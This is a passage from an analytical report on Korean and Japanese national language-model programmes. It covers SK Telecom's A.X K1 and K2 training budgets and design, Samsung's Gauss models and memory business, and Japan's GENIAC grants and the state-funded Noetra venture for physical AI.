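LG has not published a test of whether the model needed 750 billion parameters to improve this much, which would have required giving the 236-billion-parameter model the same eight weeks of training. Lim's argument that larger models have more room to improve is plausible, but better training would probably have helped the smaller model as well.

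LG calls K-EXAONE 2.5 a technology verification model, a trial of methods that the company will use in its entry for the contest's third round. Lim aims for that entry to reach frontier-level performance by January 2027. LG has about 1,000 state GPUs for the round, which could do about 6.5 × 10^24 operations in five months if they ran constantly at the rate assumed above. That is four times the compute used to pre-train the first K-EXAONE, but it also has to cover experiments and post-training.

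The target is also somewhat at odds with what the laboratory tells its customers. At the September event where Lee offered to supply Samsung, LG said it cared less about being first with the smartest general AI than about building models that do practical work efficiently, 황 reported. The state contest rewards general ability, but LG's factories mostly need the smaller models.

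## SK Telecom's A.X and Samsung Gauss

SK Telecom and Samsung both build language models, and both belong to groups that make memory chips. SK Telecom, one of the three teams left in the Korean model contest, lets anyone download its A.X models. Samsung, which is not in the contest, keeps its Gauss models for its own staff and products and publishes almost nothing about them.

### From Alibaba's weights to its own

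In July 2025 SK Telecom released two families of models, A.X 3.1 and A.X 4.0. It trained the A.X 3.1 models itself, and the larger one has 34 billion parameters. It built the A.X 4.0 models by further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on Korean text. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Releases Proprietary LLM 'A.X 3.1' as Open Source* lists the two families separately and calls only the 3.1 models independently developed.

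SK Telecom applied to the contest that same month. Because the rules excluded models like A.X 4.0, it trained its entry, A.X K1, from random weights in about four months and presented it on 28 December 2025.

*A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes using the small version of A.X 4.0, which descends from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, to rephrase Korean web pages into extra training text. A.X K1 still counts as trained from scratch, but its training data probably retains some of Alibaba's influence.

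### A design worked out from a compute budget

SK Telecom started from the time and the chips it had. It planned to train for 75 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 GPUs and assumed that each would sustain 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second, an estimate it took from the Chinese lab DeepSeek's account of training its V3 model. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the budget was

75 × 86,400 × 1,024 × (3.84 × 10^14) ≈ 2.55 × 10^24 FLOP.

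As a rule of thumb, training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens. With the compute available, a model with 33 billion active parameters, the number SK Telecom chose, could train on at most 12.9 trillion tokens, and one with 66 billion could train on half as many. SK Telecom kept active parameters low so that the model would answer quickly, rather than choosing the split between parameters and tokens that would get the most out of the training run.

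Adding experts hardly affects this budget, so SK Telecom could choose the total parameter count separately. It put 192 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, with nine active per token as in LG's model, for a total of 519 billion parameters.

The budget also determined two settings of the training run. One is the learning rate, which controls how far the training program moves the parameters after each batch of text. The other is the size of the batch. Earlier research on mixture-of-experts models had fitted formulas for both, in which C is the total compute:

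learning rate = 1.1576 × C^(−0.1529) ≈ 2.15 × 10^(−4)

batch size = 0.0694 × C^0.3644 ≈ 54 million tokens

SK Telecom used 2.1 × 10^(−4) and 64 million tokens. The larger batch made better use of the chips.

The tokenizer's vocabulary would have about 132,500 tokens under another published formula. SK Telecom chose 163,840 because a model trained on more text can use a larger vocabulary. An average sample of general Korean text takes 527 tokens with this tokenizer, 812 with a recent OpenAI tokenizer, and 906 with Qwen3's.

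### Why the chips ran slower than planned

SK Telecom's engineers measured a training speed about a quarter of what they had assumed, then raised it in steps. The last column of the table shows how long 1,024 GPUs would have needed at each speed to perform the planned 2.55 × 10^24 operations.

| Setup | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the plan | 384 | 75 |
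| First measurement | 95 | 302 |
| Experts spread over 8 GPUs instead of 32 | 261 | 110 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 289 | 100 |
| Faster calculation of the error | 302 | 95 |

The biggest gain came from reducing traffic between chips. No single GPU can hold all the experts in a layer, so the training program spreads them over several and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. With 32 GPUs, much of that traffic crosses the network between machines, which is far slower than the links inside one. Eight GPUs normally sit in the same machine, so traffic among them stays on the faster links.

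Even at the best speed, pre-training would have missed the deadline by about three weeks, so SK Telecom increased the number of GPUs from 1,024 to 1,536 a few days into the run. Pre-training took about 73 days in all. SK Telecom was probably better placed than most of its rivals to find the extra 512 chips at short notice, since it was renting GPUs to the government at the time.

The training run seems to have used less compute than planned. Cheon and colleagues give the training data as about 10 trillion tokens, but the three stages they describe add up to 9.26 trillion. By the rule of thumb, that is between 1.8 and 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 72 to 78 percent of the planned compute. This works out to an average of roughly 200 trillion operations per second for each GPU over the 73 days, about half the original assumption. Part of the gap comes from work that the rule of thumb leaves out, and part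 probably comes from interruptions and slower training on long documents. A.X K1 still had more pre-training compute than LG's K-EXAONE, which beat it in the January evaluation.

At the speed SK Telecom's planners assumed, 1,536 GPUs running for 73 days would have done 3.7 × 10^24 operations, about twice what the token count implies. Anyone who estimates a model's training compute from the number of chips and days can make the same mistake.

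### Merging two models into one

Writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering helps a model on hard problems but wastes time and money on easy ones. SK Telecom wanted users to be able to switch the reasoning on and off within a single model. However, a model trained on answers with and without reasoning at the same time often gives the wrong kind, and finding the right mixture of examples can take many expensive attempts.

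SK Telecom instead made two copies of the pre-trained model. It trained one copy on answers with reasoning and the other on direct answers, then averaged them, parameter by parameter:

merged weight = 0.8 × reasoning weight + 0.2 × direct-answer weight

If a parameter was 0.50 in the reasoning copy and 0.30 in the other, it became 0.46 in the merged model. Averaging works here because both copies started from the same trained weights and had not moved far from them. Averaging two models that started from different random weights would normally produce a useless model. SK Telecom and its consortium partner Krafton gave the reasoning copy a weight of 0.8 so that the merged model would not lose its reasoning ability.

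The merged model sometimes reasoned when it should have answered directly, or failed to mark where its reasoning ended. SK Telecom corrected this by training it on pairs of answers to the same request, one with reasoning and one without, so that the model had to rely on the user's setting to choose between them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Badly marked reasoning lost another point, so a correct answer with that fault scored zero.

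The direct mode remained weaker. On KMMLU's Korean exam questions, A.X K1 scored 80.2 with reasoning and 73.0 without, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 76.5 with reasoning and 78.7 without. SK Telecom attributes the weak results without reasoning to its smaller compute budget, but the budget was the same for both modes, so it can't fully explain why A.X K1 beat DeepSeek on this test with reasoning and lost without it. The 80 percent weight on the reasoning copy may have contributed.

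SK Telecom dropped the merging step for the next model, A.X K2, and trained a single copy on paired answers from the start.

### A.X K2: more parameters, less training

A.X K2 came out in late July 2026 with 688 billion parameters, 169 billion more than A.X K1. The whole increase comes from raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so adding 64 experts to each of 60 layers adds 169 billion. The number of active parameters stayed at 33 billion.

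SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from random weights, whereas LG enlarged its existing model. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of about 8.2 trillion training tokens. That comes to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than for A.X K1. The run took about 70 days on 512 GPUs, a third as many as for A.X K1, because SK Telecom had moved to Nvidia's newer B200. Each chip sustained about 5.2 × 10^14 operations per second, close to the rate assumed above for LG's chips.

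SK Telecom had 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text but time to train on only about half of it, so it scored every document for educational value and later for difficulty. In the first stage, it used 3.7 trillion of its 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text and 1.1 trillion of the 1.4 trillion tokens it had collected in Korean. It was less selective with Korean because good Korean text is scarce. The first stage was still about 73 percent English and 15 percent Korean, and the largest source of English text was a collection that Nvidia publishes.

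The new model also needs less computation to process long documents. For each new token, a small component picks the 2,048 earlier tokens that look most relevant, and the model attends only to those, which make up 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token document. LG's model reduces computation by attending only to the most recent tokens in most layers. SK Telecom had tried a similar method for A.X K1 but abandoned it because it was unreliable when several GPUs shared one long text.

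SK Telecom announced that A.X K2 beat A.X K1 by an average of 32.2 percentage points on 14 benchmarks, and 안 and 서 (2026) repeated the figure in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. The gain was 32.2 percent, or 18.2 points. SK Telecom's model card on Hugging Face, *A.X K2*, lists both models' scores on 14 benchmarks, and the average rose from 56.6 to 74.8. The announcement also reported a gain of 83.9 points on long documents and agent tasks, which is again a percentage. The score for long documents rose 154 percent, from 26 to 66, and the score for customer service with tools rose 14 percent, from 86 to 98. These increases average 83.9 percent before rounding.

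A gain of 18 points is still large for a model that had less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Better data and more post-training probably account for most of it. Reinforcement learning for A.X K1 covered only instruction following, while for A.X K2 it also covered tool use, users' preferences and safety. A.X K2's weakest result is on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web. With at most ten searches allowed, it scored 9.3, while the six other models SK Telecom tested scored between 13.4 and 29.1. SK Telecom says it gave the model little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

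### Who uses A.X

SK Telecom (2025) presented A.X K1 as a "teacher model", whose answers would be used to train smaller models, and compared it to public infrastructure. Most people will use the smaller models. A lightweight version of A.X K2 runs in A. (pronounced "A-dot"), SK Telecom's assistant, which had more than 10 million subscribers at the end of 2025. The full A.X K2 needs at least four of Nvidia's large B300 chips to run.

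SK Telecom also plans industrial and military uses. It planned to demonstrate a factory version on a cold-rolling line at the steelmaker KG Steel in the second half of 2026, followed by field trials. For the defence ministry, it made three compressed versions of A.X K1, which use less memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The company and the ministry plan to deploy them in all branches of the armed forces. The factory projects are weaker evidence of demand than the military ones, since KG Steel had not yet tried the model when SK Telecom announced them.

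SK group companies also use A.X models. SK hynix uses a lightweight version of A.X K2 in internal tools for drafting documents and managing information. Before A.X K1 came out, more than 20 institutions, including several SK companies, had promised to try it.

SK Telecom says it wants its next model to have around a trillion parameters so that it can compete with the leading global developers. However, the step from A.X K1 to A.X K2 suggests that data and post-training matter at least as much as size.

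### What Samsung uses Gauss for

Samsung banned outside AI chatbots in May 2023 after employees reportedly typed sensitive company data into ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the ban probably led to Gauss. The first generation of Gauss, from November 2023, had one model for writing and translating text, one for writing code, and one for creating and editing images.

Gauss2 followed a year later as a single family, in three versions, that can process text, code and images together. Its most successful use seems to be the coding assistant code.i. Samsung reported that use of code.i had quadrupled in a year and that about 60 percent of the software developers in its device division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, were using it. Samsung also argued that a company can more easily adapt a model to its own tasks if it built the model. That argument is strongest for tools like code.i,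 which have to work with code Samsung wants to keep secret.

The future of Gauss looked doubtful in early 2025. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that February. PhoneArena's *Samsung abolishes work on its AI, discards isolation driven business model* then relayed a Korean report that Samsung would give up Gauss and turn to outside suppliers. Samsung did buy from outside suppliers, but it also kept developing Gauss. According to Shaik's *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models* (2025), by November 2025 Samsung's research division had improved the models and made a tool for building AI agents with them.

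In June 2026 Samsung Electronics gave ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex to all its employees in Korea and to everyone in the device division worldwide. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) calls it one of the company's largest business deployments. The uses include research, manufacturing and software development, where Codex now overlaps with code.i. Gauss began as a substitute for ChatGPT, but most of its intended users now have access to ChatGPT.

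### Why Samsung publishes so little

Samsung has not publicly released Gauss's weights or a technical report comparable to SK Telecom's. In a summary of its training data dated 1 January, Samsung (2026) reports using public data, data it licenses or buys, and synthetic data. The summary gives little idea of how much of each it uses, and it excludes AI in Samsung products that comes from other companies. Samsung probably published it because California's requirement that developers publish such summaries took effect that day.

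Samsung probably publishes little about Gauss because it has no reason to publish more. SK Telecom's reports help it win state support and attract outside developers, whereas Samsung sells phones and chips. Galaxy buyers do not choose a phone by the parameter count of the model that summarises calls, and competitors could learn something from a detailed report. Without more published detail, nobody outside the company can say how good Gauss is or whether Samsung trained all of it from scratch.

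### Google's models on Galaxy phones

Samsung planned to have its AI features on 800 million mobile devices in 2026, and Clarke, Abdullahi and Ticong (2026), in *Samsung Doubles Down on Galaxy AI*, describe this as deepening its reliance on Google's Gemini. A phone maker that size needs models that work in dozens of languages and can answer hundreds of millions of users. Google's models can do both, and Galaxy phones already run Google's Android. Gemini is also far stronger than any model Samsung is known to have. Samsung itself speaks of choice, and in February 2026 it described an "inclusive AI ecosystem" that it builds partly with other companies.

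Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026) lists four model names from hidden menus in the November 2026 test version of One UI 9.5, Samsung's phone software: Gauss 4 E2B, Gauss 3.8 3B, GaussA 26B-A4B and GaussA 30B. They appear beside Google's Gemini Nano and Gemma, which suggests that Samsung's engineers can switch between the two companies' models for the same task. The code also checks whether a Gauss file is on the phone, so at least one of the models probably runs on the phone rather than on a server.

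The numbers in the names suggest where each model would run. With strong compression, at half a byte per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes and one with 26 billion takes up 13, about the entire memory of an expensive phone. The two larger models are therefore almost certainly meant for servers. "A4B" would mean 4 billion active parameters.

The label "E2B" also raises the question of whether Samsung trained Gauss 4 E2B from scratch. Google uses the label for small Gemma models with an effective size of 2 billion parameters, and Samsung could legally train Gemma's open weights further. If it did, Gauss 4 E2B would not count as trained from scratch. Samsung may instead have borrowed only the naming style or the design. The name is not enough to tell which, and Samsung has not announced the model.

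The same test software refers to a private cloud that would process requests without Samsung knowing who sent them. Leon's *Samsung Is Building Its Own Encrypted Cloud*, citing the website Android Authority, reports that the code lists Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and the German image model FLUX.2 alongside Gauss. Samsung had not switched the service on. If it launches in this form, Korea's largest company will run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, an arrangement that the science ministry refuses to count as a national model. Samsung's purpose is to protect users' data, which depends more on who runs the servers than on where the model comes from.

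### The memory business

Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor in an AI accelerator and feed it data. They took about 83 percent of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and 63 percent of revenue from DRAM, the broader class of working memory that includes HBM. Playtech's *Sam Altman negociază cu Samsung pentru mai multe cipuri de memorie* takes these figures from the research firm Counterpoint.

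Demand for HBM is well ahead of supply. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung has sold its entire HBM output for 2027, and that SK hynix says firm contracts and continuing negotiations account for its production through 2029. An SK hynix executive told investors that customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply. The research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121 percent in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to a more expensive generation. In *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck* (Lee, 2026), Sanjeev Rana of the brokerage CLSA called memory the main bottleneck in the AI supply chain.

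The buyers of memory include the companies whose models compete with Korea's. Memory makes up about a third of spending on data centres, and the five largest builders plan to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Altman meets Samsung executives as chip crunch deepens*. If the share holds, about $1 trillion of that will go to memory. The Korean government's frontier programme has a GPU budget of 3.85 trillion won, or roughly $2.9 billion. The same share of that budget would be a little under $1 billion, about a thousandth of what the five builders would spend on memory.

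### OpenAI, Nvidia and the data centres in Korea

In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK for Stargate, its programme of giant data centres. They projected memory demand of 900,000 silicon wafers a month. Jie points out that this was a production target, not a binding order.

Altman returned to Seoul at the end of October 2026. He met about 50 Samsung executives, then had lunch with SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won. Samsung described its meeting as a seminar on AI in business, and TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported that neither company had announced a new supply deal. Samsung and SK hynix have so little memory left to sell that they can wait for better terms.

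The Korean data centres are further behind. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to explore joint projects with SK Telecom and Samsung companies, including floating offshore centres, but a year later they had not settled budgets or building schedules. OpenAI's finances are part of the difficulty. It had secured about $11 billion in commitments towards an initial target of $30 billion, according to The Tribune's *Altman turns to Samsung, SK as AI expansion faces chip supply challenges*, though the companies have not confirmed those numbers.

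Nvidia buys HBM from the Korean companies and sells them finished accelerators. In October 2025 it announced that Samsung and SK would each build a computing centre with more than 50,000 of its GPUs, in Samsung's case mainly to improve chip manufacturing. Each centre would have about 100 times as many chips as SK Telecom used to train A.X K2. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has visited Korea twice since 2025 to strengthen these ties, and so has Lisa Su of its competitor AMD.

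### What a chip maker gains from its own model

Every large model needs memory, whoever trains it, so Samsung earns about as much from a server that runs a Korean model as from one that runs ChatGPT. It therefore has little to gain or lose if a national model succeeds, and it would make sense for Samsung to leave the expensive work of training one to others and spend its money on chip factories. Its memory sales could explain why Samsung holds back on Gauss even if it is not trying to avoid competing with its customers.

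Samsung's remaining reasons to build Gauss are its phone business and secrecy. A small model that runs on the phone costs Samsung nothing per request, works without a connection and keeps personal data on the device. It also gives Samsung an alternative to cite in negotiations with Google. These purposes don't require a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

SK Telecom also argues that a country needs its own very large model to test its chips. It argued in 2025 that only a model with more than 500 billion parameters puts realistic pressure on memory bandwidth and on the links between processors. Rebellions, a chip designer in its consortium, could use A.X K1 to test its chips. But any open-weight model of that size would work, including DeepSeek's, and SK hynix can also learn what its memory must handle from Nvidia, which buys it.

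SK Telecom has stronger reasons than a chip maker to build its own model. It sells subscriptions, computing capacity and AI services, and a model it controls lets it offer all three to customers, such as the armed forces, who will not send their data abroad. It also has a stake in Anthropic, so it would still benefit from a foreign rival's success if A.X failed.

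## Japan's state programs and SoftBank's part in them

SoftBank is in a similar position in Japan to SK Telecom in Korea. Its mobile operator trains language models and rents out GPUs, and its parent company owns a stake in OpenAI. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) began in 2024 by spreading grants over dozens of developers, and in 2026 it put most of its AI money into one new company, Noetra, which is to build models for robots. Unlike Korea, Japan never held a contest with elimination rounds.

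### GENIAC, a program of many grants

The Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) began in February 2024. METI runs it with NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research. According to NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, GENIAC helps developers get the computing they need and runs a community where they can learn from one another. METI chose 10 recipients for the first round, 20 for the second and 24 for the third. The first 10 included Fujitsu, the University of Tokyo and the startups Preferred Networks and Sakana AI.

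Preferred Networks used its grant to train PLaMo-100B, a dense model with 100 billion parameters, from random weights on about 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

about four fifths of what LG later used to pre-train K-EXAONE. GENIAC could therefore pay for a serious training run.

Many later recipients built on existing models instead. HeadTopics' *経産省、国産AI開発へ5年で1兆円超支援へ 海外依存脱却狙う*, a summary of a Japanese news feature, counts ten such companies, four of which had chosen Chinese models. Building on an existing model was sensible for startups with a few months of computing time and a product to finish.

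According to the same summary, the ministry worried mainly that foreign AI would absorb data containing Japanese manufacturers' know-how. That fear is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on a foreign company's servers, but it applies less well to the Chinese models, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines sends nothing back to the developer. NEDO argues more convincingly that a country that builds all its specialised models on foreign ones has to accept the foreign developers' decisions about future versions. Those decisions include how much electricity those versions use, which matters because Japan imports most of its energy.

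GENIAC continues with a narrower scope. METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) assigns it industry-specific models, datasets, robot models, and prizes for applications. The general model that others would build on became a separate project.

### Sarashina and SoftBank's subsidised GPUs

SoftBank's mobile company set up SB Intuitions in 2023 to build Japanese language models. The subsidiary trained its Sarashina2 models from scratch, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In 2024 it upcycled the largest, reusing its trained weights to build a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts. LG used upcycling for K-EXAONE two years later. SoftBank puts the mixture-of-experts model at about 460 billion parameters. The version it sells to businesses, Sarashina mini, has 70 billion parameters, and the government is testing it along with other domestic models.

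The state supported this work mainly by subsidizing hardware. Nvidia reported in 2024 that METI planned to give six companies about 114.6 billion yen ($740 million) to build AI computing infrastructure. SoftBank's share was up to 42.1 billion yen, towards an investment of about 150 billion yen. SoftBank said it had more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs by July 2025, roughly ten times as many as each team in Korea's contest has now.

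Under GENIAC, the state helps developers pay for computing for a limited period. SoftBank, by contrast, keeps its subsidised machines. It can use them to train Sarashina and later rent them to other companies, so the subsidy also supported its cloud business.

SoftBank also sells the models of OpenAI, Sarashina's strongest competitor. In February 2025 it announced a joint business with OpenAI to supply large Japanese companies with a service called Crystal intelligence, and said that SoftBank's own companies would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. That is about 470 billion yen, more than the Japanese state is giving Noetra in its first year. The two product lines can coexist if customers use OpenAI for general work and Sarashina for data that must stay in Japan. But SoftBank's salespeople have little reason to offer Sarashina to customers without that restriction.

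### How one company came to build the state's model

HeadTopics traces the policy change partly to Junichi Miyakawa, who runs SoftBank's mobile company. In December 2024 Miyakawa saw what OpenAI's o3 could do and concluded it was in a different class from the models Japanese companies were competing over. A few days later Miyakawa raised this at a METI council on semiconductors and digital industry, which helped bring the companies together. From autumn 2025 the ministry worked out a plan to spend more than 1 trillion yen over five years.

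NEDO opened the call for proposals in late March 2026. By 12 April SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had set up a company to apply, each with a stake of more than 10 percent, according to The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (2026). NEDO selected the company together with the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute. The company took the name Noetra, and METI calls the project FRONTia.

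SoftBank is involved at nearly every stage. One of its executives argued for a joint effort, it co-founded Noetra, the company that won, and Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, previously led the work on Sarashina. This overlap is not surprising, since few people in Japan have that experience. But it leaves the government with no second developer to compare with Noetra, whereas Korea's ministry can compare several teams.

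NEDO also changed the form of the support. GENIAC subsidises work that companies want to do for themselves, but under FRONTia the state commissions and pays for the work. NEDO explained in March 2026 that no private company in Japan could afford enough GPUs alone, and that whether a general foundation model has a market depends heavily on outside events, such as a foreign government applying its trade controls abroad. Three months later, Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models.

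### What Noetra plans to build

Noetra has 44 investors, including its four founders. Its launch announcement names 42 of them, including Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, but not NTT. Most of the engineers are on loan from the founders, other investors and AIST. Engineers from Preferred Networks do much of the development, and IDC reports that the startup's head leads the joint research. AIST studies theory and new designs with 13 research institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge, according to yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

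Noetra plans three kinds of model. Japanese fiscal years begin in April, so fiscal 2026 ends in March 2027.

| Fiscal year | Planned model | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A reasoning model for language, with good Japanese | Japanese providers' existing data centres |
| 2028 | An "omni-modal" model that handles text, images, video and audio | Noetra's own, from June 2028 |
| 2030 | "Real-world native AI" that understands space and physical properties | Noetra's own |

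The last stage is the reason for the project. Physical AI is the industry's name for AI that perceives its surroundings through cameras and other sensors and controls a machine, such as a robot arm or a car. Noetra's model would mostly do this indirectly, with robot makers training it further for their own machines or using it to generate artificial training data.

Noetra's own data centre is to have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Construction starts in April 2027, and yam News reports that the site is in Sakai, near Osaka. IDC calculates that the data centre's theoretical speed will be at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, Japan's leading AI computing platform. If the machines start on time, Noetra will have at most ten months with them before its second model is due. According to TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs*, Rubin should enter volume production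 in the second half of 2026, so it will be about two years old when that model is due.

Until June 2028, Noetra depends on other companies' machines. Miyakawa said at the launch that SoftBank would provide AI infrastructure. If SoftBank charges for it, the state will pay to use machines it helped SoftBank buy. SoftBank is also turning part of a former Sharp display factory in Sakai into a data centre, and Noetra could become a tenant there, although KDDI, another large operator, also has a data centre in the city.

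### Who pays, and the 1.8 trillion yen estimate

The state has committed up to 1 trillion yen for fiscal 2026 to 2030, including 387.3 billion yen in the first year. In the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, that is 77 percent of Japan's AI budget for the year, which rose from 196.9 billion yen to 502.7 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates the shift, because the government paid for GENIAC's latest round from an earlier supplementary budget.

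The 44 companies have contributed very little, about 1 billion yen in total, or roughly 23 million yen ($150,000) each on average, according to Báo Mới's *Lý do khiến chi phí dự án AI quốc gia của Nhật*. The state is putting in about 387 times as much in the first year alone. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* nevertheless describes Noetra as a private consortium in which the four founders hold the majority. Korea plans to take shares in its frontier developers, whereas Japan's return depends on Noetra making the weights available to Japanese companies and on those companies using them.

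In November 2026 several outlets reported that the cost would reach 1.8 trillion yen by fiscal 2030, but their reports are not independent. Báo Mới, a Vietnamese news site, took its article from another Vietnamese outlet. *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增，日媒* (孙, 2026), published in a Chinese newspaper, attributes the figure to a Nikkei Asia article of 21 November. The 1.8 trillion is therefore one newspaper's report of an expected cost, not a government-approved budget. The article attributed the increase to higher memory chip prices and a weaker yen.

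Korea's own purchases make the estimate believable. Money Today's *Next-generation chip 'Rubin' keeps getting more expensive* (2026) reports that the Korean government allowed 27.5 billion won for each rack of Rubin chips. A rack holds 72 GPUs, so 140 racks hold about 10,000 and cost 3.85 trillion won, exactly the sum in Korea's budget proposal. Noetra needs 382 racks:

382 × 27.5 billion won ≈ 10.5 trillion won ≈ 1.2 trillion yen.

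At the price in Korea's budget, about $20 million per rack, Noetra's machines alone would cost more than the whole project was supposed to. The Korean figure may include networking and other equipment, which would make this comparison less exact. In July TechSpot cited a much lower estimate of $5 million to $7 million per rack, but that estimate left out memory, networking and cooling.

If the 1.8 trillion is right, the Japanese government would have to provide about 350 billion yen in each of the remaining four years instead of about 150 billion. Much of the extra money would go to Samsung and SK hynix, which sell most of the memory in these machines. The government could instead keep to the original total and buy fewer GPUs.

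Kazuo Hiyane of the Mitsubishi Research Institute already considers fewer than 30,000 GPUs far too few for a physical AI model with a trillion parameters, 孙 reports. That many would be enough for pre-training on text. Even if each Rubin chip did only the 5 × 10^14 operations a second assumed above for older chips, 27,500 of them could repeat K-EXAONE's pre-training in about 30 hours. Hiyane's objection applies to the other work that physical AI needs: processing video, labelling it with language models, generating synthetic data and running simulations. Japanese companies would also need time on the machines to adapt the model. The objection becomes stronger as Noetra takes on more of this work.

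### How the state can change course

METI plans to check Noetra's progress every quarter and to hold larger reviews to decide whether to release the next year's funding. NEDO says outside experts will test the models and can recommend stopping. This gives the government some control, but the program has only one developer. Korea could drop Naver and still have three teams, whereas if METI stopped Noetra in 2028, Japan would have a half-used data centre and no other national model of that kind.

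The targets are also loose. Korea's contest has its 95 percent, however hard that is to apply. In April METI left the performance target for the first year to the committee that would select the developer, and NEDO intends to revise the measures every year because no standard test for multimodal models exists. The targets that METI did set are easier to meet:

- at least one model released each year
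- 30 papers at major conferences in fiscal 2026, and 60 in fiscal 2028
- by fiscal 2030, use of the model by 80 percent of the companies that are working on physical AI with state support

METI counts a company as a user even if it only trains on synthetic data from Noetra's model. Since the target covers only companies that receive public money, the government could meet it by requiring them to use the model as a condition of support. A count of companies that choose Noetra's model without a subsidy, when Nvidia's or a Chinese one is available, would be more informative.

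METI's one concrete goal for the early models is that they match the basic performance of the open models Japanese companies commonly use now. That is a modest goal for a project of this size, and those open models will have improved by the time Noetra reaches that level.

### The case for physical AI

The government starts from the view that Japan has fallen too far behind in chat models to catch up by the same route. Cabinet Office and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG事務局説明資料* (2026) argues that the competition is moving from who can train on the most web text to who can combine data from real workplaces with machines that act in them.

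Japan's factories have years of records on work histories, skilled operators' techniques and strict quality data, according to @IT. Japan also has Fanuc and Yaskawa, two of the world's leading makers of industrial robots, and many suppliers of precise motors and sensors. The Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略* describes how these strengths could reinforce one another, as working robots produce data that improves the model, and a better model makes it worthwhile to install more robots. Japan's labor shortage should help, because employers who can't fill jobs have a reason to try machines that are still imperfect.

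The weak point is the data. To learn to control a robot, a model needs examples from many different situations that pair what the sensors registered with what the machine did next. A conventional industrial robot repeats a programmed movement, and @IT notes that it stops with an error when something is out of place. A year of its records may hold the same movement a million times. Quality records show whether a part was good, but not how a worker's hands corrected a bad one. Japan's existing data may therefore be excellent for predicting faults or tuning a process, but much less useful for teaching a robot to handle unfamiliar objects. Companies would have to record the data for that specially, with real machines and expert labelling, which is slow and expensive.

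Simulation is cheaper, but a model that works in a simulator can fail on a real machine because of small differences in friction or lighting. Noetra's planned synthetic data would have the same problem unless the model represents the physical world very accurately, a capability not due until fiscal 2030.

Noetra also needs the owners of the data to share it. Its investors include three competing makers of machine tools, Okuma, DMG Mori and Yamazaki Mazak, and three competing makers of robots. Each would benefit most if the others contributed data and it didn't. IDC warns that companies that do share valuable data may each demand a model suited to their own products, and that the result could be "optimal for no one". Noetra could reduce both problems by releasing a general model that each company trains privately on its own data, but then the shared model wouldn't be trained on the factory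 data that is supposed to set it apart.

Foreign companies are also competing in this field. Tesla is converting car production lines at its Fremont factory to make humanoid robots, @IT reports, and Chinese companies mass-produce cheap ones. Nvidia offers open models for robots, Cosmos and GR00T. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, all Noetra shareholders, committed to building on them in the week of Noetra's launch. They can use both companies' models, and Nvidia supplies Noetra's chips, so it is hardly opposed to the project. But Noetra's most important customers already have a free alternative two years before its data centre opens.

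Safety concerns could slow the cycle of robots and data. A model that chooses its actions by probability can't guarantee that every movement is correct, and a robot's mistake can injure someone. @IT reports that robot taxis are spreading in the United States and China, while Japan remains cautious and is still running road trials. This caution may well prevent accidents, but Japanese robots would collect data more slowly than their foreign rivals.

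The government hopes to win more than 30 percent of the world market for AI robots in 2040, a share it values at about 20 trillion yen. Such forecasts depend mostly on what they include. METI's estimate of 60 trillion yen for the whole market comes from the consultancy McKinsey, while a Japanese research firm that also counts humanoids, self-driving vehicles and drones estimates 189 trillion yen. IDC expects sales of commercial humanoids, only one kind of robot, to pass 47 billion yen in Japan in 2030, about an eighth of what the state is paying Noetra this year.

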